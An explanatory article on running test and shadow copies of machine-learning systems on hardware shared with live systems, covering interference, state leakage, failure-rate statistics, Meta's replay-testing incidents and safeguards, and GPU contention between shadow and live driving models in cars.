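# Running a test copy of a machine-learning system on the same hardware as the live one: what can go wrong

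## What a test copy shares with the live system

A live system is a deployed machine-learning model, together with its software and hardware, whose outputs reach users or control something. A test copy is a second running instance of that system, which engineers use for testing while the live one keeps serving users. Teams often run the copy on the live system's machines or let it call the same databases and services, which saves money and makes the test more realistic. But the copy can then slow the live system down or take in its data, and the live system can change how the copy behaves. Either effect makes a passed test weaker evidence about the live system than it seems.

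A model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers set during training. To answer a request, a server combines the input with those weights through many multiplications and additions. Large models usually do this on a GPU (graphics processing unit), a chip with its own memory that carries out thousands of simple calculations at once. A GPU working on one request would be partly idle, so the server gathers several requests into a batch and processes them together.

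Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. The server stores the intermediate results for the earlier text, called keys and values, in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess that text for every new token.

### Shadow deployment

In a shadow deployment, the test copy receives copies of live inputs, and the team records its outputs without using them. Uber's *Continuous Integration and Deployment for Machine Learning Online Serving and Models* (2021) describes a primary model that answers requests as usual while the service duplicates some or all of the traffic to a shadow model, typically for days or weeks. The service logs both predictions for the same request so that engineers can compare them. By 2025, according to *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety*, over 75% of Uber's critical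 online use cases used shadow testing, on a platform that serves more than 15 million predictions per second at peak. Amazon Web Services offers its customers the same arrangement, and its *Shadow tests* explains that only the production model's response goes back to the caller.

*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes a canary release as moving a small fraction of real traffic to the new version, and an A/B test as measuring the new version's effect on the business. In both, unlike in a shadow test, some users receive the new model's outputs. A shadow model still uses memory and processor time that the live system may need, although engineers tend to think of it as harmless because nobody receives its outputs.

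### What counts as a copy

An exact clone has the same weights, code and settings as the live system. A changed candidate is a version that the team may put live later, such as a model retrained last night or the old weights on newer serving software. Most shadow deployments test candidates. Uber retrains many of its models daily or weekly, and AWS lets customers change the model, its software container or the type of machine. If a candidate's output differs from the live system's, the difference may be the improvement that the team wanted. A clone should produce the same output as the live system, so a difference points to a fault or to something different in the surroundings.

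Philosophers and logicians also use "copy" for a system that someone has retrained or rebuilt. Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems*, study this kind, where the copy has either a different training set or a different learning algorithm. They grade copies by comparing output probabilities with the original's:

- A "justifiably trustworthy" copy gives every possible output the same probability as the original.
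- An "equally trustworthy" copy does so for the outputs that matter to the user.
- A "weakly trustworthy" copy gives those outputs an equal or higher probability, and has the same set of possible outputs.
- An "almost trustworthy" copy may also differ in which outputs are possible.

Their example for the weaker grades is a diagnostic program that slightly overestimates serious hepatitis, which may be good enough if doctors use it only to suggest further tests.

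Only the strictest grade suits an exact clone, and the paper does not deal with shared machines. Ceragioli and Primiero take a result more relevant to testers from earlier work by Angius and Primiero. For certain inexact copies, if the copy satisfies a safety property, the original does too, because any violation in the original would reappear in the copy. A tester would like to make this inference, but it depends on violations reappearing, which is uncertain on shared hardware.

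### Levels of sharing

The live system and its copy can share a great deal or almost nothing. The table runs from most to least.

| Level | What both use | Typical arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Process | One running program and its memory | A server program loads both models |
| Batch | One round of computation | A model server computes test and live requests together |
| Cache | Stored results, such as a KV cache | The copy reads entries that the live system wrote |
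| GPU | One chip and its memory | Two server programs run on the same GPU |
| Host | One machine's processor, main memory, disk and power supply | Each system has its own GPU in the same machine |
| Network service | A database, message queue or prediction server | Each system has its own machine but calls the same service |
| Hardware model only | The design of the chip | Separate machines contain the same type of GPU |

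Hardware can also be partly shared. Nvidia's MIG feature, for example, divides one GPU into separately assigned parts, so two tenants (users or programs sharing a machine) share less than they would on an undivided GPU but more than they would on two GPUs.

Models in a single deployment can also share a container and input data. In the 2021 account, Uber loads multiple models into the same container, a package of software that runs as a unit. A bad model there can make prediction requests fail and may interrupt the other models. Too many models in memory can cause pauses or out-of-memory errors. The service fetches features, the input values that a model needs, from an online store. For the shadow model, it fetches only the features that the primary model does not already use. This avoids duplicate work, but a wrong value in a shared feature reaches both models, so comparing their outputs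 may not reveal the error.

AWS keeps the test copy further apart from the live system. Its shadow model can run on a different type of machine behind the same endpoint, the network address that receives requests. AWS does not allow shadow tests on endpoints that host several models. Meta's test services, which call live prediction servers, also share with the live system at the network level.

### Isolation and the ways it fails

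Two systems are isolated if nothing one does can change, slow or reveal what the other does. Interference is any effect one system has on another's outputs, speed or availability through something they share. State leakage occurs when data that one request or program left behind reaches another that should not have it. A side channel is an unintended way to learn about a program from its effects on shared resources, such as changes in timing. If two programs deliberately use such a channel to pass messages, it is called a covert channel.

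In the classic description of this problem, *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson imagined a customer who runs a service program written by someone else. The customer wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the customer's data to the program's owner. Blocking access to files and messages is fairly straightforward, but two of the leaks Lampson lists are harder to see.

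A service can leak data to another program on the same machine through file locks. If the operating system refuses to open a file for one program while another is writing to it, the service can signal a one or a zero by holding a file open or closing it, and the outside program can read the bit by trying to open the file. With three such files, one for the data and two to keep time, the service can transmit a steady stream of bits. The service can also leak data through load alone. It varies how much it computes and how much it reads from disk, and a program running alongside it reads the message from changes in the machine's speed. This channel is noisy and possibly very slow, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code still gets the message through as long as the service has any effect on performance.

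Lampson used "covert channel" only for routes that nobody intended to carry information, such as system load, and counted the file lock as a storage channel. Usage has since widened. In *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, Shmatikov's lecture slides on Lampson's paper list locks as covert channels alongside load and power consumption, and use "timing channel" for cases where the timing of an event carries the information.

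A program that calls no other program cannot leak information, but Lampson thought total isolation "quite impractical", since even the operating system's routine sharing of memory and processor time can carry a signal. A trusted supervisor could instead make the program's visible behaviour match a pattern that the customer sets, for instance by slowing the program down. This may be inefficient, and it is more efficient to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

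The service in Lampson's confinement problem might be hostile. A team's own test copy normally isn't written to smuggle data out, so deliberate leaks are mostly not a concern. But the copy can still affect the live system unintentionally when it holds a lock or fills a memory bus that both use.

### From the copy to the live system

A result from a test copy supports a conclusion about the live system only through assumptions. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, make this point about test environments in general. They sort the assumptions under fidelity, coverage, observability, containment, transfer and governance, and argue that a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. For a test copy and a live system, the assumptions come down to five premises:

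1. The copy has the same weights, code and settings as the live system.
2. The copy performs the same computation under the same load.
3. The copy works with the same stored state.
4. The test leaves the live system unchanged.
5. No shared fault hides an error from both.

A copy with identical weights can still fail premise 1, because "settings" covers many things, including the code that computes attention, the step that relates each token to the earlier ones. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, ran the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 prompts with two implementations of the same attention formula. In 32-bit arithmetic, their results agreed almost exactly. In a common 16-bit format, which rounds more coarsely, the model's first choice of next token differed on 8.0% of prompts. Attestation, a signed statement from hardware identifying the software it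 is running, can help check for such differences in code.

That the test copy runs under the same load as the live system is a separate assumption, because the server forms batches from whatever traffic arrives, and the make-up of a batch can slightly change the results. Load also determines how long requests wait and whether they time out. A copy that receives a tenth of the traffic on its own machine may never have a full queue.

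Stored state includes the KV cache, saved conversations, feature values and configuration. A copy that starts with an empty cache computes everything from scratch, so it won't reproduce an error caused by a corrupted entry in the live system's cache. A tester who looks only at the copy will record a pass even though the live system gives the wrong answer.

If the test copy takes memory that the live system needs, users may get slower answers or none. This also makes the comparison between the two systems less reliable, because the logged live outputs now come from a disrupted system.

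What the test copy and the live system share matters most when testers define a failure as a disagreement between the two. Two instances with the same weights make the same mistakes. If they also read the same faulty input or use the same faulty chip, they can produce matching wrong answers, which are logged as agreement.

### Three thousand tests without a failure

Suppose a copy handles 3,000 independent requests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/3000), or about 0.0998%. So with 95% confidence, the failure rate is below about 0.1%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the same formula for software that reads invoices and bank statements, and puts the minimum for a 0.1% bound at about 2,995 error-free cases. For n tests without a failure,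 the 95% bound is approximately 3/n. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses this approximation to show that a bound of one failure in a billion takes roughly three billion runs by sampling alone.

The 0.1% bound on the failure rate applies to the copy under the conditions of the test. It applies to the live system only if the conditions match, and even a modest mismatch can make the live failure rate much higher. Suppose 2% of live requests arrive when the cache is full, but the copy's cache never filled up. The test then supports the bound only for the other 98% of requests. If all the requests that arrive when the cache is full fail, the live failure rate is about 2.1%, some twenty times the figure in the test report. Running ten times as many tests would not help, because none of them would involve a full cache.

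A shared fault also distorts the figure if the testers count only disagreements between the copy and the live system. If the live system repeats half of the copy's errors, the log contains only the other half, and the bound doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. If the live system repeats all of them, the log can't be used to set a bound.

The bound also assumes that requests fail independently. If the 3,000 requests come from 100 conversations of 30 requests each, and a conversation either fails throughout or not at all, the testers have run only 100 independent trials and the bound is about 3%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* warns against treating pages from a single bank statement as independent. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, call the assumption of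 independent, identically distributed requests "only approximate, at best" for the driving software they study. They also show that records that omit the type of each failure can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. Sharing machines probably makes failures less independent, since one slow spell affects many requests in a row.

### Fidelity against isolation

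Fidelity is how closely the conditions of a test match those of live use, and some evidence suggests that higher fidelity helps reveal faults. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) put a simulated robot arm through six rounds of software upgrades. Shadow deployment revealed 40% of upgrade regressions that were invisible to evaluation in a sandbox, a closed test environment. The "live" robot was also simulated, so the exact percentage may not apply to other systems.

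A separate set of test machines isolates tests from the live system, but Uber describes three drawbacks in an account of how its services keep test and live traffic apart. The second set costs money, it drifts away from the live one as teams update the two at different times, and if it is smaller, it gives poor estimates of how much load the live one can take. The alternative is to send test traffic through the live services, but then the company has to separate configuration, logs, metrics, storage and message queues for every service involved.

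*Simplifying Developer Testing Through SLATE* (Srivastava, Srivastava and Rathi, 2022) describes an Uber tool that has a test version of a service call live instances of everything it depends on, "for guaranteeing the best fidelity". Much of the article is about preventing the problems this can cause. A test ride must not summon a real driver, so only test accounts can reach the test version. By default, the test version would also read from the live message queues, and live services could pick up its test messages, so the engineers changed the queue software to label and route each message. These precautions reduce fidelity slightly, because the requests come from test riders rather than real ones.

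Sharing a GPU or a host involves the same trade-off at a lower level. It can support premise 2, because the copy runs on the same chip with the same drivers, alongside the same workloads and through the same peaks in traffic. The support is incomplete because the machine carries both the live load and the copy's during the test, so engineers measure a more crowded machine than the one the live system runs on afterwards. Uber can pause its shadow models when the service is under pressure, which protects users but also removes the busiest minutes from the test.

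Meanwhile, the other premises get harder to defend. If the copy can reach the live system's stored state, it can overwrite entries or push them out, and then neither system has the state it would have had alone. The copy also competes for memory and time, so premise 4 may not hold. A failing memory chip or a bad driver can corrupt both systems' outputs. Moving the copy to its own machine removes most of these dangers but makes the test much less realistic. If the second machine has the same model of GPU, both systems still share any flaw in the chip's design.

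## Meta's test services that call live prediction servers

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, runs its test copies on separate machines from the live system. Some tests have still crashed live servers, because the copies call live services over the network. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes two such failures in the software that recommends posts and videos, and the safeguards Meta has since added.

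### Record-and-replay testing

In record-and-replay testing, a team saves a sample of live requests and later sends them to a test copy at whatever rate it chooses. Meta does this with a platform called ServiceLab. Chow, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *ServiceLab* that the platform tests about a thousand services and machine-learning models, mostly for changes that would make them slower or more expensive to run. For the largest service, which uses more than half a million machines, a 0.01% increase in processor use is enough to raise an alarm.

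That service calls hundreds of others, each with its own dependencies. A team could also record the other services' responses and play them back, but according to *MIRAGE* (2026), a paper on stand-ins for such services, this fails on error conditions, boundary cases and request parameters that the recording never captured. Changed code may also make calls that the old code never made. Copying the other services would avoid these problems, but some hold huge datasets, such as the graph of connections between billions of users. Chow and colleagues consider a separate copy for each test uneconomic.

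ServiceLab therefore lets test copies call live services, but takes precautions against lasting changes. For the largest service, it lets the copy read from live databases and caches but drops its writes. It blocks other calls unless engineers have put them on an approved list, so code that depends on blocked calls may go untested. Chow and colleagues were not concerned about the extra load on live services, because it is negligible next to the traffic from billions of users, but a test can do serious damage without adding much load.

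### From a user's request to a prediction

When someone opens a feed, a query and aggregation service collects the posts that might appear, and a ranking service scores and orders them. The ranking service fetches feature values from feature services and sends prediction requests to an inference gateway, which passes them to the prediction service. That service's workers (running server programs) compute the predictions on GPUs or similar accelerators. Scoring one set of posts can take many calls.

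The prediction service also hosts many different models, and Instagram gives an idea of why. It uses machine learning to order the feed, rank comments, pick out important notifications and suggest whom to tag, according to Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025). Each of these uses can have its own stages for selecting candidates, early ranking and late ranking.

To test a change to one service in the chain, the platform starts two versions of that service on closely matched machines. The control is a clone of the live service, running the existing code, and the treatment includes the proposed change. Both receive the same recorded requests, so an unusually heavy request adds load to both. The platform chooses at random which version gets each request first. It records between one in 100,000 and one in 14,800 live requests, and the test uses those from the last one to four hours.

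Neither version answers users, so a crash in either one affects only the test. But their outgoing calls can reach live services. Meta allows this because some of those services are hard to copy. Feature services use huge stores of constantly changing data. A copy with slightly older data would return different values for the same request, which could be mistaken for an effect of the code change. Copying the prediction service would mean reserving scarce accelerators for every model.

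Replay preserves the contents of requests but not the mix of requests that a live server handles at once, or the order of requests in a user's session. It also misses anything newer than the recording. Chow and colleagues describe a change that increased an advertising service's use of capacity by 0.62%. ServiceLab missed it because it affected only types of request that engineers had introduced after the recording. *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale* (Wang, Chow and colleagues, 2025) explains that, for reasons like this, Meta runs a second system that looks for slowdowns in the live services.

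### A dormant bug and a malformed tensor

The first failure began with a change to how the live ranking service handled timeouts. When a request took too long, the new code cancelled it and freed the memory that held its data. But a background task extracting features for the request could keep running, and if it then tried to use the freed memory, the worker crashed. The change had passed its checks because ordinary traffic rarely took this code path at the time.

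Later, a record-and-replay test sent valid requests from ordinary traffic to the live ranking service. A request triggered the bug only if it timed out during feature extraction. Replaying requests repeatedly at a high, controlled rate changed how long they waited in queues and what the caches held. Requests that had gone through normally for users could now time out at that stage, and live ranking workers began to crash and restart.

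Meta's monitoring detected the crashes quickly, but it pointed to the ranking service and not to the test that was triggering them. Engineers had to separate test requests from users' requests before they could stop the right tests. They then fixed the bug separately. The test had found a real bug, partly because the replay did not reproduce live timing, but the bug crashed live workers instead of test ones.

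The second failure came from a fault in the proposed change. The ranking service sends features to the prediction service as a tensor, an array of numbers, with one row for each post and one column for each feature. Its shape is written [batch, features], where batch is the number of posts. For one model configuration, the changed code treated a feature that varies from post to post as if it were the same for the whole request, and sent a tensor with a single row, of shape [1, features].

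The malformed tensor reached the live prediction service and triggered an assertion (a built-in check that halts a computation) on the accelerator. The affected workers could not serve requests again until they restarted. The ranking copy that had sent the tensor appeared healthy, so engineers had to combine evidence from the test, the gateway and the model. The same kind of failure later recurred through other request paths because engineers had difficulty finding every service that could send such a tensor.

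Software outside Meta has had a similar weakness. *CVE-2025-62372* (2025), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a security flaw in vLLM, a program for serving language models. From version 0.5.5 until the fix in 0.11.1, a user could crash a server for models that also take images or other media by sending an input with the right number of dimensions but the wrong shape. A faulty test copy could send the same input by accident.

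### One bad request per worker

Engineers call it fan-out when one request leads to calls to many servers. The damage from this kind of crash depends on how many workers the bad requests reach, which can be many even if the test adds very little traffic.

Suppose the prediction service has 1,000 workers, each handling 100 requests a second, or 6 million requests a minute in total. If a test sends one malformed request to each worker within a minute, it adds about 0.017% to the traffic. That increase is too small to notice on a graph of the load, but all 1,000 workers stop. If they take two minutes to restart, the service misses about 12 million requests. If each ranking request leads to 50 prediction calls, 20 replayed ranking requests are enough to cause this outage.

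Load balancing, which normally protects a service from failed workers, causes more of them to fail here. If a balancer picked workers at random, including those already down, 1,000 malformed requests would stop about 632 of 1,000 workers. A balancer that skips failed workers sends each malformed request to one that still works, so the same requests would stop all 1,000. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* describes the same cascade in a fleet of eight workers. A harmful kind of request stops one worker, then each of the others as they take over its traffic, until the whole service is down.

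*The Tail at Scale* (Dean and Barroso, 2013) describes a precaution Google takes against such crashes, called a canary request. Some of its search systems first send a query to one or two servers, and contact the thousands of others only if a reply comes back in reasonable time. This adds little delay, since waiting for one server is much quicker than waiting for the slowest of thousands. A canary request would probably work less well for Meta's ranking service, because the service makes many different calls to different models, and one successful reply is weaker evidence that the other calls are safe.

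### Stale models and distorted monitoring

Meta keeps a count of each model's uses so it can remove old models from its prediction servers when they are no longer needed. In one case, replaying old requests for a stale model refreshed the count and delayed the model's removal. This can happen without changing anyone's recommendations. Limiting replay to recent traffic reduces the problem.

Test requests can also distort the live services' measurements. If a service can't distinguish test requests from users' requests, it counts both in its load figures, dashboards and alerts. Software that adds machines when load rises may then add them because of test requests. Several tests running at once can shift the baseline that engineers use to judge whether a service is healthy. A test can therefore change the live system even when every user gets a normal answer on time.

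### Isolated tiers, monitors and traffic pinning

Meta's strongest safeguard is the isolated tier, a group of workers reserved for test traffic. A test that needs the ranking service, for example, calls isolated ranking workers instead of live ones. This works where Meta can keep the tier's data, software and settings close to the live service's and can afford the machines. Meta has isolated tiers for some ranking services and inference gateways. The isolated ranking tiers handle billions of replayed requests a day with less than 1% of the worker capacity of the corresponding live tiers.

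Over 90 days, Nadgowda and colleagues counted more than 200,000 abnormal worker exits in the isolated ranking tiers, or about 2,200 a day. Of these, 96% were crashes on a fatal error and 3% came from running out of memory. None directly affected the workers that serve users. Many exits were repeats, in which a worker restarted and crashed again for the same reason, so there were far fewer distinct bugs. If the tests had run on live workers, they might have caused fewer crashes, because engineers would probably have stopped them sooner.

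An isolated tier protects only the service it copies. The isolated gateways still forward requests to the live prediction service, so a malformed tensor sent through one can crash live workers.

Meta uses dependency monitors for the live services that tests still call. A monitor waits for the test to settle, then checks the live service at regular intervals, comparing its crashes and errors with fixed limits and with a baseline from the start of monitoring. It cancels the test if several checks in a row find a problem. Most of these checks measure only the live service's health, so they can't show that the test caused the problem. A separate detector searches the prediction service's error records for malformed requests from the test. This detector can still identify the wrong test, because the service may record an error for a whole batch containing requests from several sources.

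Over three months, monitors cancelled about 5% of one ranking service's experiments, which made up about 87% of all its cancellations. About 81% of the monitors' cancellations followed crashes of prediction workers, whatever had caused them, so not all the cancelled tests were necessarily dangerous. The other 19%, or about 1% of all experiments, involved malformed requests traced to the test.

A separate 16-day window had 534 cancellations based on the live service's health and 14 based on malformed requests. The median time from the first detected problem to the end of the test was 62 seconds for the health cancellations and 121 seconds for the malformed-request cancellations, the slowest of which took 364 seconds. These times exclude the period before the problem was detected. At ten malformed calls a second, a test would send 1,210 calls in 121 seconds, enough to stop all 1,000 workers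 in the example above. Nadgowda and colleagues acknowledge that monitors can't prevent instant crashes, and think the prediction service should check each input before accepting it.

Traffic pinning limits how many workers a test can reach before a monitor reacts. Meta divides the workers for a model into groups called shards, and pinning sends all of a test's calls to one designated shard. If the 1,000 workers formed 50 shards of 20, malformed calls could stop only 20 workers, or 2%. Pinning is less useful against overload, because concentrating the test's calls can slow that shard down. It also can't contain a fault that spreads through shared data.

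Nadgowda and colleagues could not estimate how many crashes pinning had prevented, because nobody knows which other workers would have failed. They looked at how crashes recurred on pinned workers over 60 days, counting crashes of the same worker as one episode if they were at most ten minutes apart. Repeated bursts accounted for 39% of the crashes but only 11% of the episodes.

AWS protects its customers from one another with a more elaborate form of pinning called shuffle-sharding. If eight workers are split into four fixed pairs, a harmful request from one customer can cut off the quarter of all customers who use the same pair. But eight workers can form 28 different pairs. If AWS spreads customers over all of them, only about one in 28 loses both workers, and those who share just one with the troublesome customer can retry on their other worker. Under Meta's scheme, tests can share a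 pinned shard. A company could instead assign tests to workers the way AWS assigns customers, so that one faulty test would be less likely to disrupt others.

Meta also reduces the risk by running fewer tests. It traces which services a code change can reach and skips tests for the rest. This cut the number of test runs during code review by 25%. Nadgowda and colleagues did not measure how many bugs skipping these tests might let through.

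Nadgowda and colleagues assessed isolated tiers, monitors and pinning together by comparing the period before Meta introduced them with an 81-day follow-up. Each period contained 46% of the experiments, and the other 8% ran during the rollout. Tests still triggered faults in the follow-up, but the resource burden that Meta attributes to malformed inputs and dormant bugs fell to zero. Nadgowda and colleagues do not disclose how large the burden was before, and they left out incidents with no recorded value. They also do not estimate the measures' causal effect. Other changes at Meta may have contributed to the drop, because the company did not run a comparable set of unprotected tests during the follow-up.

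All of this evidence comes from Meta's own engineers, and most of it concerns one family of recommendation services. The same failures could happen at a much smaller company, where two bad requests might stop both model servers. The remedies are harder to apply elsewhere. An isolated tier needs less than 1% extra capacity at Meta because the live tiers are so large, but a team with two live workers would need 50% more to add even one isolated worker. Tracing errors to a test also requires each service to record who sent each request, which many systems may not do.

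### When the control feels the treatment's effects

Sending the same requests to both versions removes one source of noise, but it doesn't make them statistically independent. Both may call the same live service, so the treatment's effect on that service can also affect the control. Suppose the treatment makes so many extra calls to a feature service that every reply takes 10 milliseconds longer, which slows both versions by 10 milliseconds. If making the extra calls slows the treatment by another 5 milliseconds, the test shows a slowdown of 5 milliseconds, although the treatment actually became 15 milliseconds slower.

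*Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (Spang, Hannan and colleagues, 2021) defines this problem for A/B tests. Let T(p) and C(p) be the average results for the treatment and the control when a fraction p of the traffic uses the new version. The test measures T(p) − C(p). To decide whether to launch, engineers need T(1) − C(0), the difference between everyone using the new version and everyone using the old one. The treatment's effect on the control, C(p) − C(0), is called spillover. In the feature-service example, the test does not measure the spillover, which is 10 milliseconds.

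In a laboratory experiment, Spang and colleagues had ten applications share one network link. Applications that opened two connections got twice the throughput of those that opened one, so an A/B test would have shown a 100% gain. But when all ten opened two connections, each got the same throughput as when all ten opened one, and the network had to resend more data.

Spang and colleagues also found this bias at Netflix. In an A/B test on a congested network, capping video bitrates appeared to reduce throughput by 5% and increase delays by 5% for the capped traffic. Yet capping had reduced congestion when Netflix applied it widely. In the test, the uncapped control traffic could use the bandwidth that capping freed, which made the control look better.

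Such large biases are less likely in Meta's replay tests, because a test usually adds little to a live service's load. Pinning increases the risk, since both versions may then send their calls to the same few workers. A crash in a shared service can also disrupt both versions.

ServiceLab regularly runs A/A tests, which compare two runs of the same code, so any significant difference is a false alarm. Chow and colleagues report that over two months and 6,783 metrics, the median false-alarm rate was 0.6%, but for a tenth of the metrics it was 40% or more. These rates count differences even if they are too small for ServiceLab to report, and some of the variation comes from the test machines. In ordinary tests, though, the most common cause of false alarms was another event at the same time, such as a second test or a software update, in the tested service or in one that it called.

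In one such case, a configuration error had overloaded some of a live service's machines, and test copies that called those machines looked slower than they were. ServiceLab can run 25 trials of the same change in parallel, but if all 25 call the same overloaded service, their errors are not independent, so repeating the test helps less than it otherwise would.

One alternative is a switchback experiment, in which all the traffic alternates between the old version and the new one. When Spang and colleagues simulated this design with their Netflix data, the bias fell substantially. *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* (2026) recommends switchbacks when a new version disturbs shared state over time, but the analysis has to allow for effects that carry over from one period to the next. If the new version crashes some prediction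 workers just before the switch, the old version starts its turn with fewer workers. The two versions would also no longer face the same live conditions at the same time, which is much of the reason for running them as a pair.

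## Shadow models in cars: competing for one computer's time

Meta can set aside separate machines for its tests, but a carmaker can't easily do that in customers' cars. A second driving computer would add cost, heat and power use to every vehicle, so the obvious place to run a candidate driving model is the computer that already runs the live one. The candidate receives the same camera images but can't steer or brake.

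### What Tesla has disclosed

Tesla announced shadow tests in its cars in October 2016. Chapman's *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars* (2016) reported that new cars would get a computer with 40 times the processing power of the previous one. Their self-driving software would run in "shadow" mode, so that Tesla could see which accidents the software would have prevented or caused had it been driving. A year later, Electrek's *Tesla deploys new computer vision capability as it increases Autopilot data-gathering effort* (2017) described new vision features that someone inspecting a Tesla's software had found running in the background.

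In a letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which Automotive Testing Technology International quoted in February 2018, Tesla said that hundreds of thousands of customers' cars were running features in the background "without actuating vehicle controls". Tesla could compare these features with its existing driver assistance and with what human drivers did. The quoted passages don't specify whether the features ran on the same processor as the live system, how much memory bandwidth or power they could use, or what happened when the computer ran short of resources. These details matter for safety because a background feature can slow the live system even if it doesn't control the car.

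The load also depends on what a manufacturer means by shadow mode. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023), which credits Tesla with introducing the approach on mass-produced cars, describes a module that checks the live system's results for signs of trouble. It flags, for example, an object for which two cameras give conflicting results, or an obstacle ahead that the planner takes no action to avoid. Such checks could need much less computation than running a complete second driving model.

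Research cars have more spare computing capacity. *EDGAR* (2023) describes a test vehicle with added computers and sensors for self-driving software. One mode electronically disconnects the steering and other controls so the software can run in "ghost mode" on the added computers.

### How a neighbour slows unchanged code

Two models can slow each other down even if each has its own part of the GPU. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PairSight*, gave each of two models its own compute units, which have small private caches. All the units still share a larger cache and the channels to main memory. Liu and colleagues approximate the time that a step of the model takes as

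T ≈ T_compute + N_miss × (L_base + Q_shared)

Here T_compute is the time for arithmetic, and N_miss is the number of memory accesses that go out to the shared cache or main memory. Each access takes L_base without competition, plus a queueing delay, Q_shared, caused by the neighbour's traffic. The neighbour can change only Q_shared. This delay usually slows steps that mainly move data more than steps with a lot of arithmetic, which can often hide most of it by calculating while they wait for data.

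Suppose the live model has 50 milliseconds (ms) to find the objects in a camera image. Running alone, it needs 35 ms, with 15 ms spent on arithmetic and 20 ms waiting for memory. If the candidate's traffic makes every memory access take 87.5% longer, the waiting time grows to 37.5 ms and the total to 52.5 ms. The live model now takes 50% longer, when the deadline allows only about 43%, although its code, weights and input haven't changed.

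A car moving at 30 metres per second travels only 7.5 cm in the extra 2.5 ms, but delays can build up. If an image arrives every 50 ms and the model processes all of them in order, each image waits 2.5 ms longer than the one before, and after a second the queue alone adds 50 ms. Discarding late results prevents the queue, but if every result is late, the planner gets no new object positions.

*Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) describes a configuration of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in which the software that locates the car has a 20 ms deadline. Object detection and tracking run on a 100 ms timer, and control runs on a 30 ms timer. Yano and Azumi think developers can't rule out rare missed deadlines, because running times vary so much with the scene, the state of the hardware and other work on the computer.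 The worst case can exceed even the longest measured time plus a safety margin.

Autoware's fallback is an emergency stop in which the car estimates its position from its own motion. Copies of the emergency-stop software run on the main computer and on a separate backup controller. A shadow model on the main computer could slow both the live model and the emergency software there, so the backup controller would be an important protection.

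### Measured slowdowns

Some older results come from deliberately extreme tests. In *Integrating NVIDIA Deep Learning Accelerator (NVDLA) with RISC-V SoC on FireSim* (2019), four processor cores wrote to main memory as fast as they could while a neural-network accelerator ran on the same simulated chip. The accelerator took up to 2.5 times as long as it did alone. It did not slow down when each core's data fitted in that core's private cache.

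*Interference-Aware Scheduling for Inference Serving* (Mendoza, Romero and colleagues, 2021) reports measurements of ordinary neural networks sharing cloud machines, covering 14 models and seven machine types. The image classifier DenseNet201 took up to 1.8 times as long when it ran beside a large network called NASNetLarge, but less than 1.2 times as long beside ResNet101. With the same slowdowns, the 35 ms computation would take up to 63 ms in the first case and less than 42 ms in the second, so the choice of the other network could decide whether the car meets its deadline. The slowdown also varied with the type of machine, so a figure from a cloud server is a poor guide to a car.

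Liu and colleagues measured the effect on individual steps of computation on data-centre GPUs. Their set-up closely resembled a shadow test, with a high-priority model sharing the GPU with a low-priority one. The slowdown of a single step ranged from negligible to more than twofold, depending on what ran beside it. When the image classifier ResNet-50 had few compute units, it took up to 1.31 times as long beside ResNet-101 as beside the language model BERT. The gap narrowed as ResNet-50 got more units.

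A common rule of thumb is to pair a model that does a lot of arithmetic with one that moves a lot of data. Liu and colleagues found that this protects only the arithmetic-heavy model. The data-heavy step they tested slowed markedly when run beside an arithmetic-heavy step, and even more beside another data-heavy one. This is a problem for shadow tests because a candidate with the same structure as the live model has its data-heavy steps in the same places. If both models start when a camera image arrives, those steps will tend to run at the same time. Starting the candidate a few milliseconds later might help.

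Giving the live model priority is not enough either. *UrgenGo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in software for a self-driving bus, an image-based object detector's 95th-percentile latency rose by 30% when it shared the GPU with a 3D object detector, even though the image detector had higher priority. The two still competed for cache and memory, and a GPU can't interrupt a block of low-priority work that it has already started. A 30% slowdown would turn 35 ms into 45.5 ms, which is just within the deadline, but one run in twenty would take even longer.

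UrgenGo intercepts the commands that start work on the GPU and briefly delays less urgent work when it would collide with more urgent work. Zhu and colleagues replayed recorded bus data on a Jetson AGX Orin, one of Nvidia's small computers for robots and vehicles. The software missed 29.9% of its deadlines with Nvidia's default scheduling and 7.8% with UrgenGo. All the competing tasks belonged to the working system, and the experimenters had tightened some deadlines, so these figures don't estimate the effect of adding a shadow model. They do suggest that a busy driving computer may have little time to spare for one.

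Running a second model can also slow the GPU by pushing the board close to its power limit. Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, measured the highest rate at which each of six image models could run alone without a timeout. They then ran one model at that rate while gradually speeding up a second process. On a Jetson Orin Nano, they used an Nvidia feature called Green Contexts to give each process half of the GPU's compute units, but many runs still timed out. The two models together had pushed the board close to its limit of about 20 watts, and the GPU's clock repeatedly dropped to about half its maximum speed. At half speed, the 15 ms of arithmetic in the example would take 30 ms, and the total would reach 50 ms even if memory were no slower.

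Martín and colleagues repeated the test on the larger Orin AGX, with the same number of compute units per process and the clock fixed at the Nano's top speed. The timeouts fell drastically, which supports power as the main cause. But the AGX also has more memory bandwidth, so power may not be the only cause.

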